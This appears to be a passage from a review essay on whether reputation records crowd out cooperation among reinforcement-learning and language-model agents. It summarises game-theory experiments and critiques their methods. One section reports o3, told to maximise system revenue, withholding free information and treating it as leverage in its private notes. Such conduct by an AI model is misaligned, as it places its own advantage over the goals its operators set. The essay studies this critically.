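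After each interaction, the agent moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff. Helping immediately reduces its payoff by c. When another agent later helps it, the agent credits the benefit, b, to its own most recent decision as a donor. Suppose c = 1, b = 10, and all estimates start at zero. After the agent helps, its estimate for helping falls to −0.1, then rises to 0.91 if the next donor helps it. If the agent refuses, helping looks better if the next donor also refuses, because the estimate for refusing stays at zero, but refusing looks better if the next donor helps anyway, because that estimate rises to 1.

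An agent can therefore learn to help only if others already treat it according to its reputation, and at the start of training none do. This may explain why, according to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Anastassacos and colleagues (2021) found that Q-learners with public reputation labels did not learn to cooperate from scratch. To get cooperation, they had to add agents with fixed strategies or an "introspective" bonus, which rewards an agent for what it would have earned against a partner like itself.

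The bonus may make reputations unnecessary. As Song and colleagues describe it, the agent's reward is α times its actual payoff plus 1 − α times its payoff against the imagined partner. If the imagined partner simply makes the same move as the agent, helping changes the reward by

(1 − α)b − c,

whatever the real partner does. An agent that values its partner's payoff at k times its own gains exactly the same amount from helping when k = 1 − α. Once 1 − α is larger than c/b, the agent has a reason to help everyone, with or without reputations.

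Smit and Santos added no such bonus. They compared many rules for updating reputations, each fixed in advance. Stern judging worked well when the benefit of helping was ten times the cost. Agents then fairly consistently learned to help partners with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, or learned a related strategy. With smaller benefits, success depended on how many agents started with estimates that already favoured discriminating.

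Every reputation in this experiment was either good or bad, so no agent met a partner with a blank record. Anyone who deployed such agents would have to label newcomers good or bad, and that label would determine whether the newcomers received help.

Smit and Santos considered 256 rules for updating reputations, many of which judge the same act differently depending on whether donor and recipient belong to the same group. Under some biased rules, it is stable for majority members to help only one another while the minority helps nobody. If the majority always defects, there is no stable strategy in which minority members cooperate, even with one another. The majority can still cooperate when the minority defects.

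Some of the learned strategies also depended on group membership. In one, the agent helped every member of its own group, whatever their reputation. An experimenter who tested such an agent only with partners from its own group would mistake it for an unconditional cooperator.

### Reputation as part of the reward

Designers can also reward an agent directly for having a good reputation. In LR2, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, an agent's payoff is multiplied by

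β + (1 − β)P,

where P is its reputation, between 0 and 1, and β determines how much of the payoff is safe from a bad reputation. Each agent also learns how to rate its neighbours, with ratings that improve its own payoffs by changing how they behave. A small penalty discourages ratings that differ from those of other agents.

This can make cooperation worthwhile. For example, if β = 0.5 and all the neighbours cooperate, a cooperator with a reputation of 0.75 keeps 87.5 per cent of its payoff of 1 per neighbour, or 0.875. A defector with a reputation of 0.1 keeps 55 per cent of 1.3, or about 0.72, so it earns less even though all its neighbours cooperate with it.

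Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that could see reputations but were not rewarded for them. The table shows how often agents cooperated in two versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In both versions, mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 1 and mutual defection gave 0.

| What the agents had | Defector earns 1.1, lone cooperator −0.1 | Defector earns 1.3, lone cooperator −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
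| **Neighbours' previous moves only** | 0% | 0% |
| **Reputation as an input** | 95% | 0% |
| **Reputation as an input and in the reward (LR2)** | 100% | 98% |

Seeing reputations was enough for cooperation when the temptation to defect was small, but not when it was larger. The cooperation rates do not show how LR2 agents treat a disreputable partner, because each agent must make the same choice for all four neighbours in a round.

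The agents learned ratings that resembled scoring, the rule that counts every act of help as good. Defectors' reputations stayed below 0.1, while cooperators' averaged about 0.75 even in a difficult game. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned ratings with a fixed scoring rule, cooperation was almost as common (80 per cent instead of 82 in one game). Stern judging, which had worked best for Smit and Santos, produced no cooperation. A likely reason is that an agent that makes one choice for all its neighbours can't satisfy this rule when some of them are good and others are bad.

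Under scoring, an unconditional helper keeps an excellent reputation. An LR2 agent might therefore learn to cooperate with everyone, because its reward improves with its reputation whether or not others discriminate. But another of Ren and colleagues' experiments suggests that its cooperation depends on how other agents behave. When a tenth of the agents ignored reputation and pursued only their ordinary payoffs, overall cooperation fell from 82 to 35 per cent. Even if those agents never cooperated, the others can have cooperated at most 39 per cent of the time. When three in ten agents ignored reputation, cooperation disappeared.

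The formula may contribute to this fragility. Song and colleagues point out that a good reputation magnifies losses as well as gains. With β = 0.5, a lone cooperator facing a loss of 0.3 loses the full 0.3 if its reputation is perfect, but only 0.15 if its reputation is zero. The agents with the best reputations therefore have the most to lose by cooperating with a defector.

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used reputation differently. They compared 120 people with two populations of 120 trained agents, all playing Clean Up, the orchard-and-river game that Wang and colleagues also used, in groups of five. Each agent received its apples minus a penalty of

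α × (its shortfall below the group's average cleaning) + β × (its excess above that average).

Here an agent lost about 2.7 points (α) for each unit of cleaning below the group average and about 0.18 (β) for each unit above it. If the average is 10 units, an agent that does 6 loses 10.8 points, while one that does 14 loses 0.72. If nobody else cleans, an agent that joins them in the orchard loses nothing. The reward itself therefore makes conditional cooperation attractive, before the agent has learned anything about how others respond to its reputation.

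In the identifiable condition, agents had information about how much each member had recently cleaned, while in the anonymous condition their information was much poorer. Both agents and people cleaned significantly more when they were identifiable, and their groups collected more apples and relied more on taking turns in the river.

Anonymity weakened the agents' incentive as well as their information. McKee and colleagues left out the contributions of agents more than nine squares away, so an agent in the orchard could miss much of the cleaning and incur a smaller penalty for doing none. The drop in cleaning is therefore unsurprising. A follow-up paper, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), instead describes the anonymous agents' information as noisy. It reports the same experiment with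 the same statistics, so it is not an independent replication.

Clean Up is also poorly suited to testing how agents treat partners with bad records. A clean river makes apples grow for everyone, including players who never clean it, so a player can fine a free rider but cannot exclude them from the benefits of cleaning.

### Reputations that agents learn to assign

In COOPER, Song and colleagues' own method, each agent learns how to combine its neighbours' opinions, how to revise a partner's score after an encounter, and how to act on the score. Agents learn all three from the game's ordinary payoffs, so the method needs no fixed updating rule or bonus for a good reputation. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, agents cooperated 72.6 per cent of the time in a population of ten where a few agents had most of the connections. With the same amount of training, cooperation was 39.8 per cent among 30 agents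 and 33.6 per cent among 60.

The analysis of agents on a fully connected network, where everyone hears everyone else's opinions, shows how agents treat partners with bad or blank records. Scores run from −1 to 1, and newcomers start at 0. An agent always helps a partner whose score is above −0.3, which includes newcomers, and never helps one whose score is below −0.6. Between those thresholds, its chance of helping rises steadily with the partner's score.

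The learned scores are closer to a tally of favours than to a judgement of character. When an agent helps a partner, the partner's score falls by about 1, and when the agent refuses, the partner's score rises by about 1. Two agents that follow the rule help each other in the first round, which lowers both scores from 0 to −1. In the second round they refuse each other, the scores return to 0, and the cycle starts again.

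In this two-player summary, the score that an agent gives its partner depends only on the agent's own moves, and the agent helps every other round whatever its partner does. A partner that always refuses receives 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25, while a partner that follows the rule averages 0.1. Song and colleagues describe the policy as a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. But their worked example covers only a single refusal followed by a return to the rule, which earns 0.2 over two rounds, the same as following the rule throughout.

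Permanent defection may be less profitable against the full policies, which also use gossip and the agent's own reputation. Even so, the example shows that an agent's help can depend on a record without depending on how the partner has behaved.

Agents with few connections learned to help every time unless both sides had cooperated in their latest encounter, in which case they helped only some of the time. This made them more likely to help a partner that had just refused them than one that had just exchanged favours with them, which is the opposite of tit-for-tat.

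Song and colleagues also placed one COOPER agent among nine partners with fixed strategies. Two helped everyone, and seven took reputation into account. The COOPER agent gave slightly less help to the unconditional helpers, since they would help it anyway. It did not exploit them fully, apparently because the others would have learned of its refusals. In another test, the partners refused by default but helped anyone whose reputation was high enough. The COOPER agent helped first, at a loss, and earned their cooperation. When it was well connected, its partners began to help one another too.

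*The Reciprocity Gradient* also studies a single learner among partners with fixed strategies, but calculates the effect of a good deed more directly. The learner builds models of how the others act and how they rate what they see. It uses these models to trace how a gift changes its rating, how the rating changes its reputation, and how its reputation changes what others give it later. Leaving aside longer chains through other agents' reputations, giving slightly more is worthwhile when

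b × (extra help received later per extra unit given) > c.

The term in brackets must therefore exceed c/b, the same threshold as in the simpler models of reciprocity. Ordinary learning methods have difficulty here because the extra help arrives late, comes from other agents, and is mixed with the effects of everything else the learner has done.

In one test, the learner faced a partner whose generosity rose with both sides' reputations and another that never gave anything. When gifts could be any size between 0 and 1, the new method reached 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. LR2 and TD3, a standard method, learned to give almost nothing regardless of reputation. When each pair met only once, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, the new method's result fell to 79 per cent, although its giving still depended on the partner's reputation.

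Having a record does not always lead an agent to discriminate between partners. Against many of the populations in the study, the best policy was to treat every partner alike, and all the methods learned to do so. This can be true even when the partners themselves discriminate, if their reputations settle into a pattern that makes the same response best toward all of them. Better learning does not necessarily make an agent kinder, either. In a prisoner's dilemma against two partners that used stern judging, the learner also exploited partners in good standing.

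### Agents with a reason to help everyone

The displacement claim is more plausible for agents whose reward includes the welfare of others. Hughes and colleagues describe several such designs that produce cooperation in Clean Up without reputations. One penalises an agent when it earns much more than the others. Another gives each agent a preferred ratio of its own reward to others' rewards. Hughes and colleagues expect anonymity to make no difference to these agents, because their rewards depend on how much others receive, not on which agents receive it.

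They did not test this expectation, and confirming it would not settle what happens when such an agent gains a record that others act on. As before, an agent that values its partner's payoff at k times its own gains kb − c from helping when there is no record. If records are accurate, everyone else discriminates, and the agent's latest decision determines whether it receives the next favour, then helping also secures that favour. The favour is worth b − kc to the agent, because it also counts the donor's cost.

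Under stern judging, helping a partner in bad standing forfeits this favour, while refusing preserves it. The agent does better by refusing when

kb − c < b − kc,

which simplifies to k < 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with k between one third and 1 would therefore help everyone without a record, but refuse partners in bad standing once there is one. This is exactly what the displacement claim predicts.

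Under the other three updating rules, helping a partner in bad standing never leaves the agent with a worse reputation than refusing, so the same agent should continue to help everyone. Whether a record displaces help may depend less on its accuracy than on whether helping a defector damages the helper's reputation.

None of these studies tested this prediction by training agents that have a concern for others, some with a reputation input and some without. None reports a withdrawal test, in which agents train with reputations and then lose them. McKee and colleagues tested each population only in the condition in which it had trained. When Song and colleagues removed the parts of COOPER that handle gossip or direct experience, cooperation fell or never emerged. Those agents learned without the removed parts, so the comparison doesn't show what agents would do if they lost them after training.

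When a test removes agents' reputations, the value that replaces them could decide the result. Smit and Santos code a bad reputation as 0 and a good one as 1. In COOPER, 0 is the neutral starting score and is high enough to receive help. If an experimenter replaced every reputation with 0, Smit and Santos's discriminating agents would refuse everyone, while Song and colleagues' agents on the fully connected network would help everyone. Neither result would show how the agents generally treat strangers.

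The human half of McKee and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing what happens when reputations are taken away. Every group played seven rounds in each condition, and half of the groups were identifiable first and anonymous afterwards. Comparing their anonymous rounds with those of the groups that started anonymously could show whether people cleaned less after losing their reputations than if they had never had them. The main analysis instead compares the two conditions across all groups.

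## Whether language-model agents help when no record exists

Reinforcement-learning agents trained from scratch have little unconditional cooperation for a record to displace. Language models might have more, because developers train them to be helpful. The third premise of the crowding-out argument requires agents to have some willingness to cooperate unconditionally. The simplest way to look for this willingness is to let a model help a stranger at a loss to itself, with no record in view and no instruction about what goal to pursue.

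Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, came close to this design. Their prompts explained the rules and payoffs but set no goal. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player had 100 points and could keep them or give them to a partner, who would receive double. In the dictator game, the model had 100 points and chose how many to give a partner who had none. They ran each game 100 times with five pairs of models. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other reasoned at length first.

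| Models (direct / reasoning) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, direct | Same, reasoning | Share given in the dictator game, direct | Same, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** | 95% | 16% | 50% | 42% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash-Thinking** | 96% | 3% | 47% | 30% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 / R1** | 3% | 0% | 49% | 28% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on** | 100% | 96% | 41% | 32% |
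| **Qwen3-30B, reasoning off / on** | 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

Under these prompts, four of the five models that answered directly cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time, even though they had no information about their partner. But the prompts said that future interaction was uncertain, which gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

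DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but it gave away an average of 28 points in the dictator game, where the partner gained only one point for each point given. The prisoner's dilemma alone would have suggested that R1 was unwilling to help. The partner in the dictator game started with nothing and could not take advantage of R1, whereas the partner in the prisoner's dilemma already had 100 points and might keep them. Either difference could explain why R1 gave points in one game but not the other.

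### When a model reasons first

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair, though only slightly in Claude. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 may come from other differences in their training. The Claude and Qwen comparisons avoid this problem because each uses the same model with reasoning on and off.

Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in a public goods game. Each of four players could put 100 points into a pool that was doubled and split equally among them, so a contributor lost 50 points and the other three gained 50 each. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered at once and 33 per cent of the time after 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to review its first answer cut contributions by 58 per cent. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) report in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) also found that reasoning models free-ride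 more in public goods games.

In one example from Li and Shirado, the last of GPT-4o's five reasoning steps was about maximising self-interest, a goal that was not in the prompt. Reasoning may lower cooperation partly because models treat the game as a problem with a correct answer and assume the usual objective.

A record gives a model more to think about, and a model that thinks for longer may help less, whatever the record contains. An experimenter who adds a record and sees cooperation fall would need to check whether longer reasoning caused the drop before attributing it to crowding out.

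### Help for partners who have refused

A model that helps strangers may still refuse to help those who defect. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues used a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. They asked GPT-4o what it would do as the first player, and as the second player if the first cooperated and if the first defected. The table compares its answers with those of 112 people in an earlier study and those of two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers trained further.

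| How often they cooperated | Moving first | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o trained to be self-interested** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o trained to be moral** | 98% | 89% | 6% |

Without further training, GPT-4o played nearly tit-for-tat. It often helped unknown partners, and a record could displace much of that help, but it hardly ever helped defectors, so there was almost no such help to displace. It was also more cooperative than it predicted others would be, giving only a 53 per cent chance that a partner would cooperate first. Changing the payoffs had little effect on its choices.

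However, the refusals depended on how the instructions were worded. GPT-4o cooperated conditionally under one set of instructions, but when Lu and colleagues gave it exactly the same instructions as the human participants, it kept cooperating even after its partner had defected, which is closer to unconditional cooperation.

Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever cooperated in the sequential game. Li and Shirado got similar results, and also found that GPT-4o's contributions fell over repeated rounds when it was grouped with o1.

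### Selfish goals and shared goals

An experiment reveals much less about a model's willingness to help if the prompt tells the model to maximise its own points. A model that would otherwise help everyone and one that would help nobody will both refuse almost every time if they follow that instruction, so a baseline near zero does not distinguish between them.

Cooperation despite an instruction to be selfish is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when Lu and colleagues' prompt described it as purely self-interested. It may have had a strong tendency to cooperate, or it may have failed to work out what self-interest required.

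Some models behave very differently when their goal includes other people's welfare. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) simulated a town of 225 agents in nine blocks, each with room for 50. They prompted the agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the town's total, without saying how much weight to give each. Satisfaction depended on a block's density, the share of its places that were filled. It peaked at 1 in a half-full block, and was twice the density in emptier blocks and 1.5 minus the density in fuller ones.

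An agent that moves from a block of 20 residents to a block of 25 raises its own satisfaction from 0.8 to 0.98. The 19 neighbours it leaves behind lose 0.04 each, and the 25 it joins lose 0.02 each, so the town's total falls by 1.08. Models such as o1-mini and o3-mini tended to put their own satisfaction first, although a shared message board made them more altruistic. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models consistently favoured the town, even when doing so lowered their own satisfaction.

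DeepSeek-R1 was one of these altruists, although it had never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. The town's agents could see some of one another's past decisions, so some records did exist. But R1 behaved so differently in the two settings that it is risky to treat either result as its general disposition. Its failure to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma may mostly reflect how it interpreted a game with points and no stated goal.

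### Training a model to be selfish or moral

Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training on only 400 worked examples for each type of agent. The self-interested agent's examples chose whatever earned it the most. The moral agent's examples used a utility function that gives weight κ to what the agent would earn if its partner followed the same strategy, and weight 1 − κ to what it expects to earn from an ordinary partner. In the donation game, helping changes this utility by

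(1 − κ)(−c) + κ(b − c) = κb − c.

This has the same form as kb − c, which is what helping is worth to an agent that cares about its partner's payoff. With κ = 0.5, as in training, helping is worthwhile whenever b is more than twice c.

A moral agent of this type need not help defectors. If everyone followed its strategy of cooperating first and returning cooperation, nobody would meet a defector, so imagining that everyone acts alike gives it no reason to help one, and self-interest favours refusing. The trained agent followed this pattern in most games. But in a game where players would earn more on average by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating, it returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time. This low rate also fits the utility function.

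The self-interested agent always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated beliefs implied that defecting would score higher. Lu and colleagues suggest that its training contained many games in which cooperating first was the selfish choice. In one of their examples, cooperating was worth 47.16 points and defecting 43.72, because partners were more likely to return cooperation than to reward defection. The agent seems to have learned a habit of cooperating first and kept it in games where it no longer raised the agent's score, and a record could displace a habit like this too.

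### Help that costs nothing

Yadav and colleagues studied help in a setting more like office work. Ten agents, all running the same model, had 20 rounds to complete tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sharing a piece carried no penalty, and the sharer kept a copy. Every agent's prompt included instructions to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted.

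A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks. The table shows how many tasks the models completed as a percentage of those 204. In one variant, the system sent all the requests automatically, and in another, it answered them automatically. In a third, agents earned a $1,000 bonus for each piece they shared, a tenth of what a task was worth.

| Model | Standard version | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Bonus for sharing |
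|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% | 80% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 65% | 91% | 80% | 62% |
| **o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% | 60% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 46% | 70% | 75% | 67% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% | 67% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30% | 86% | 26% | 33% |
| **o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% | 49% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% | 7% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini failed mainly because they withheld information. The models did almost perfectly when the system answered requests for them, and badly when they had to answer requests themselves. The evidence is strong for o3. In 39 per cent of the private notes it wrote before acting, o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". It treated free help as trade, although nobody had asked the agents to trade.

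The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. In the standard version, it answered 95 per cent of requests, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes mentioned withholding or leverage. It also completed far fewer tasks when the system made requests on its behalf than when it made its own. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it.

With the bonus, o3 completed almost three times as many tasks, but an ordinary response to the money could explain the whole increase. Without the bonus, an agent that cares only about its own revenue has no reason to prefer sharing or withholding, but once the bonus is offered, it should share everything it can. The increase therefore does not fit Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's definition of crowding in, which requires an incentive to do more than its effect on costs and benefits would predict.

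A short instruction raised the average number of tasks completed more than the monetary bonus did in seven of the eight models, all except o3. The instruction was to request what was needed, answer requests and submit finished tasks immediately.

Claude Sonnet 4 comes closest here to showing crowding out. It answered 88 per cent of requests without the bonus and 75 per cent with it. But each figure comes from only five runs, and the difference in completed tasks was well within the margin of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also shared freely without the bonus, responded to it by sending information that nobody had requested.

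The agents could see their message history and a public board showing how much everyone had earned. In a further variant, Yadav and colleagues hid the board, public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes. Average output rose in seven models and fell by 15 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4. Five of the eight models answered a smaller share of requests in this variant, so a greater willingness to share can't generally explain the extra output. The variant also removed too much at once to isolate the effect of the board or any other single record.

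### Promises of money and other motivating lines

In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues tested whether promising models money affects how well they do at tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as sums, Sudoku puzzles and counting zeros in a grid. Across 23 models, average accuracy was 68.1 per cent when the prompt said there was no payment and 68.6 per cent when it promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling models to act as human participants did not change this.

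Motivational wording can affect a model's performance, but it lowers performance more reliably than it raises it. Nahum and colleagues found that telling a model its effort would make no real difference lowered both the effort and the quality of its answers, as judged by another model. Encouraging lines had no such consistent effect. Belotti and colleagues argue that models have no effort to adjust, because a promise in the prompt doesn't alter the underlying computation, but that seems too strong given these results.

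Neither experiment required a model to give anything up for someone else, so an unchanged Sudoku score does not show that a reward would have no effect on a model's willingness to help.

### The nearest test of crowding out

A limited search found no direct test of motivational crowding out in language models. The closest experiment is in *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (2025), by Zhou, Wang and colleagues. They gave models the profiles of 104 invented people and asked how willing each person would be, on a seven-point scale, to help in six everyday situations, such as volunteering or lending a camera. They then repeated the questions with a reward, a moral appeal, a rule backed by penalties, or news that others were helping.

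Rewards had mixed effects. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 became more willing to help in all six situations. For recycling, some of the added messages slightly lowered willingness in several models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these messages may have provoked resistance or weakened intrinsic motivation, but not all of them offered payment. Willingness to recycle was also high to begin with, so the ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

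Even a clear drop would have been hard to interpret. Each profile stated how altruistic the person was, so some of the willingness came from the prompt. The models rated their intentions and never had to give anything up. Some rewards also changed more than the helper's payoff. The offer for donating, for example, included government matching funds, which made each gift worth more to the charity.

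In a follow-up with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, agents learned that some volunteers had received a promised reward while others had done the same work for nothing. The agents' willingness to volunteer fell by 25 to 32 per cent from the day before, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to unfairness. They did not withdraw the reward from everyone, so we cannot infer from this drop how willing agents would be to volunteer after a reward had simply ended.

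## Language-model agents with long memories

A model that helps strangers may stop helping once it has a history with them. In *The Memory Curse* (May 2026), Liu and colleagues measured how cooperation changes as agents see more of their past rounds. They tested seven small to medium-sized open models. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds in view, and the researchers ran each combination three times. The agents were told to maximise their own long-run total payoff, and they wrote brief reasoning before each choice.

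The agents played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players each kept one point or put it into a pool, which grew by half and was then split equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, and if the claims differed, the higher claimant also gave the lower one 2 points. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. In the trust game, two players earned 10 each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did, but one could earn 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

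The table shows how often agents cooperated when they could see no history, two rounds or 80 rounds. Bold marks the settings where agents cooperated less with 80 rounds of history than with none.

| Cooperation (%) with 0 → 2 → 80 rounds in view | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 → 100 → 100 | 8 → 74 → 53 | 19 → 70 → 35 | 1 → 51 → 10 |
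| GPT-OSS-20B | **47 → 92 → 21** | 4 → 44 → 5 | **21 → 42 → 3** | 3 → 29 → 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 82 → 97 → 85 | **66 → 75 → 50** | **18 → 25 → 17** | 15 → 38 → 35 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 54 → 100 → 100 | 4 → 83 → 46 | 35 → 99 → 100 | 2 → 45 → 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 75 → 4 | 2 → 93 → 13 | 3 → 93 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 37 → 100 → 100 | 11 → 99 → 98 | **26 → 89 → 8** | 5 → 98 → 98 |
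| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 → 100 → 100 | 3 → 100 → 100 | 96 → 100 → 100 | 0 → 51 → 7 |

In 18 of the 28 settings, cooperation was lower with 80 rounds of history in view than with two. Liu and colleagues call the other ten "memory immune" because, they say, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more at every history length. By their own figures, this is too strong. With no history, only Llama-3.3-70B in the traveller's dilemma cooperated that often. Two of the ten settings also dipped at short or middling lengths, Qwen to 90 per cent in the trust game with ten rounds in view and Llama-4-Scout to 0.4 per cent in the traveller's dilemma with one. The second dip looks worse than it was. The agents' average payoff was 4.00, so they must have been claiming 4 almost every time, one point short of what counts as cooperation.

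### Why more history can mean less help

Liu and colleagues' explanation is that one refusal provokes another, and both then stay in view for a long time. Suppose two agents always cooperate when they can see no refusal, and otherwise both cooperate in half of the rounds. With a two-round window, they have a one in four chance of clearing the record in the next two rounds, so forgetting can restore cooperation as forgiveness does in generous tit-for-tat. With an 80-round window, they need 80 rounds in a row without a refusal, which will practically never happen.

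A simpler explanation would be that long prompts confuse the models. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. The table's last column gives the ordinary result with only two rounds in view.

| Cooperation in the trust game | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real | 2 real rounds only |
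|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 11% | 84% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 29% | 45% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 12% | 88% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 32% | 97% | 51% |

The length of the history alone cannot explain the decline, since the models cooperated far more when given an equally long history of good behaviour. All five models also cooperated more with 78 invented rounds and two real ones than with the two real rounds alone, so a long memory can increase cooperation if its contents are good. This is strong evidence for the conditioning claim, because the researchers, not the agents' earlier play, determined most of what the agents saw.

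In the traveller's dilemma, some of the invented histories mixed rounds of the highest claims with rounds of the lowest. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3 per cent of the time after a mixed history and 42 per cent after a purely cooperative one. The two Llama models almost always cooperated in both cases. The mixture followed the proportions of high and low claims in actual play. If those proportions came from the Llama models' own play, their mixed histories contained hardly any low claims to react to, so the result would not show that they cooperate unconditionally.

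### Who stops helping

Agents with long memories might also cooperate less simply because the agents around them refuse to. To test this, Liu and colleagues put one agent that saw two rounds with two that saw 80 in the public goods game. In GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent contributed 38 per cent of the time and the long-memory agents 5 per cent. In Mistral-7B, the figures were 71 and 49 per cent. The short-memory agent contributed more even though its partners were less cooperative, so the difference must come from how many rounds it saw. The gap was only five points in Gemma and almost zero in the two Llama models.

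In the trust game, the short-memory agent cooperated more in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. The effect of memory is harder to isolate here because the two roles have different payoffs and the short-memory agent was always player 1.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that a single agent with a long memory lowers cooperation across the whole group. This happened with GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B but not with Llama-4-Scout, where both kinds of mixed group cooperated about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for groups with only short memories.

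### Written reasoning and looking ahead

When the agents had to answer without writing out their reasoning first, cooperation at 80 rounds was higher in 17 of the 28 settings, lower in four and the same in seven. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 7 per cent to 100. But in the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53 per cent of the time with reasoning and never without it. Liu and colleagues emphasise the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation the most, which makes the effect look larger than it usually was.

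Some of the results without written reasoning are also erratic. Gemma contributed 79 per cent of the time with three rounds in view, but never with two or five, which seems unlikely to reflect a judgement about its partners. Written reasoning is not necessary for the decline, since GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell without it, from 97 per cent with two rounds in view to 25 per cent with 80.

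What agents reason about may matter more than whether they reason at all. Liu and colleagues counted two kinds of words in more than 378,000 reasoning texts: those about the future or mutual benefit, and those about risk, betrayal or past patterns. When agents could see 80 past rounds, words about the future or mutual benefit made up 50 per cent of these words in the ten stable settings and 34 per cent in the other 18. But agents that have cooperated for 80 rounds have more mutual benefit to write about, so the words could as easily be a result of cooperation as a cause.

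The researchers therefore changed the reasoning directly by training Mistral-7B further on 1,751 passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. Its cooperation at 80 rounds rose from 50 to 100 per cent in that game, from 85 to 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35 to 100 in the trust game and from 17 to 96 in the traveller's dilemma.

The training passages were selected for their style of reasoning, not for the choice at the end, but 98 per cent of them ended in cooperation, so the model could have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead. It did learn more than to choose the label A0, because A0 was the cooperative option in the training passages and the least cooperative option in the traveller's dilemma. A useful control would have been a second version of the model, trained on passages that ended in cooperation for other reasons.

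The trained model also played only copies of itself, so its near-constant cooperation could come from strict reciprocity or from cooperating unconditionally. The same is true of the settings in the first table where cooperation stayed at 100 per cent.

### Eighty rounds against none

The decline from two rounds to 80 shows that a long history can be worse for cooperation than a short one. Testing the displacement claim, however, requires a comparison with no history. Cooperation at 80 rounds was below the no-history level in only five of the 28 settings and above it in the other 23. In 13 of the 18 settings where cooperation declined between two rounds and 80, it was still higher with 80 rounds than with none. Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game, for example, rose from 8.2 per cent with no history to 74.0 per cent with two rounds, then fell to 53.0 per cent with 80.

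Two of the five exceptions are weak. In the traveller's dilemma, Mistral-7B dropped only from 17.9 to 16.6 per cent. Qwen dropped from 25.9 to 8.0 per cent, but its average payoff was 3.97 both times. Any bonus in that game comes out of the other player's payoff, so the average payoff equals the average lower claim, and the Qwen agents did as well together at the end as at the start.

That leaves Mistral-7B in public goods and GPT-OSS-20B in two games. The clearest case is GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma:

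| Rounds in view | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation** | 47.4% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 84.9% | 36.2% | 23.4% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 20.6% |

The result at 80 rounds varied a lot between the three runs, but cooperation was below 47.4 per cent at every history length from five rounds up, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Having a record cannot by itself explain the drop, since one round of history doubled cooperation.

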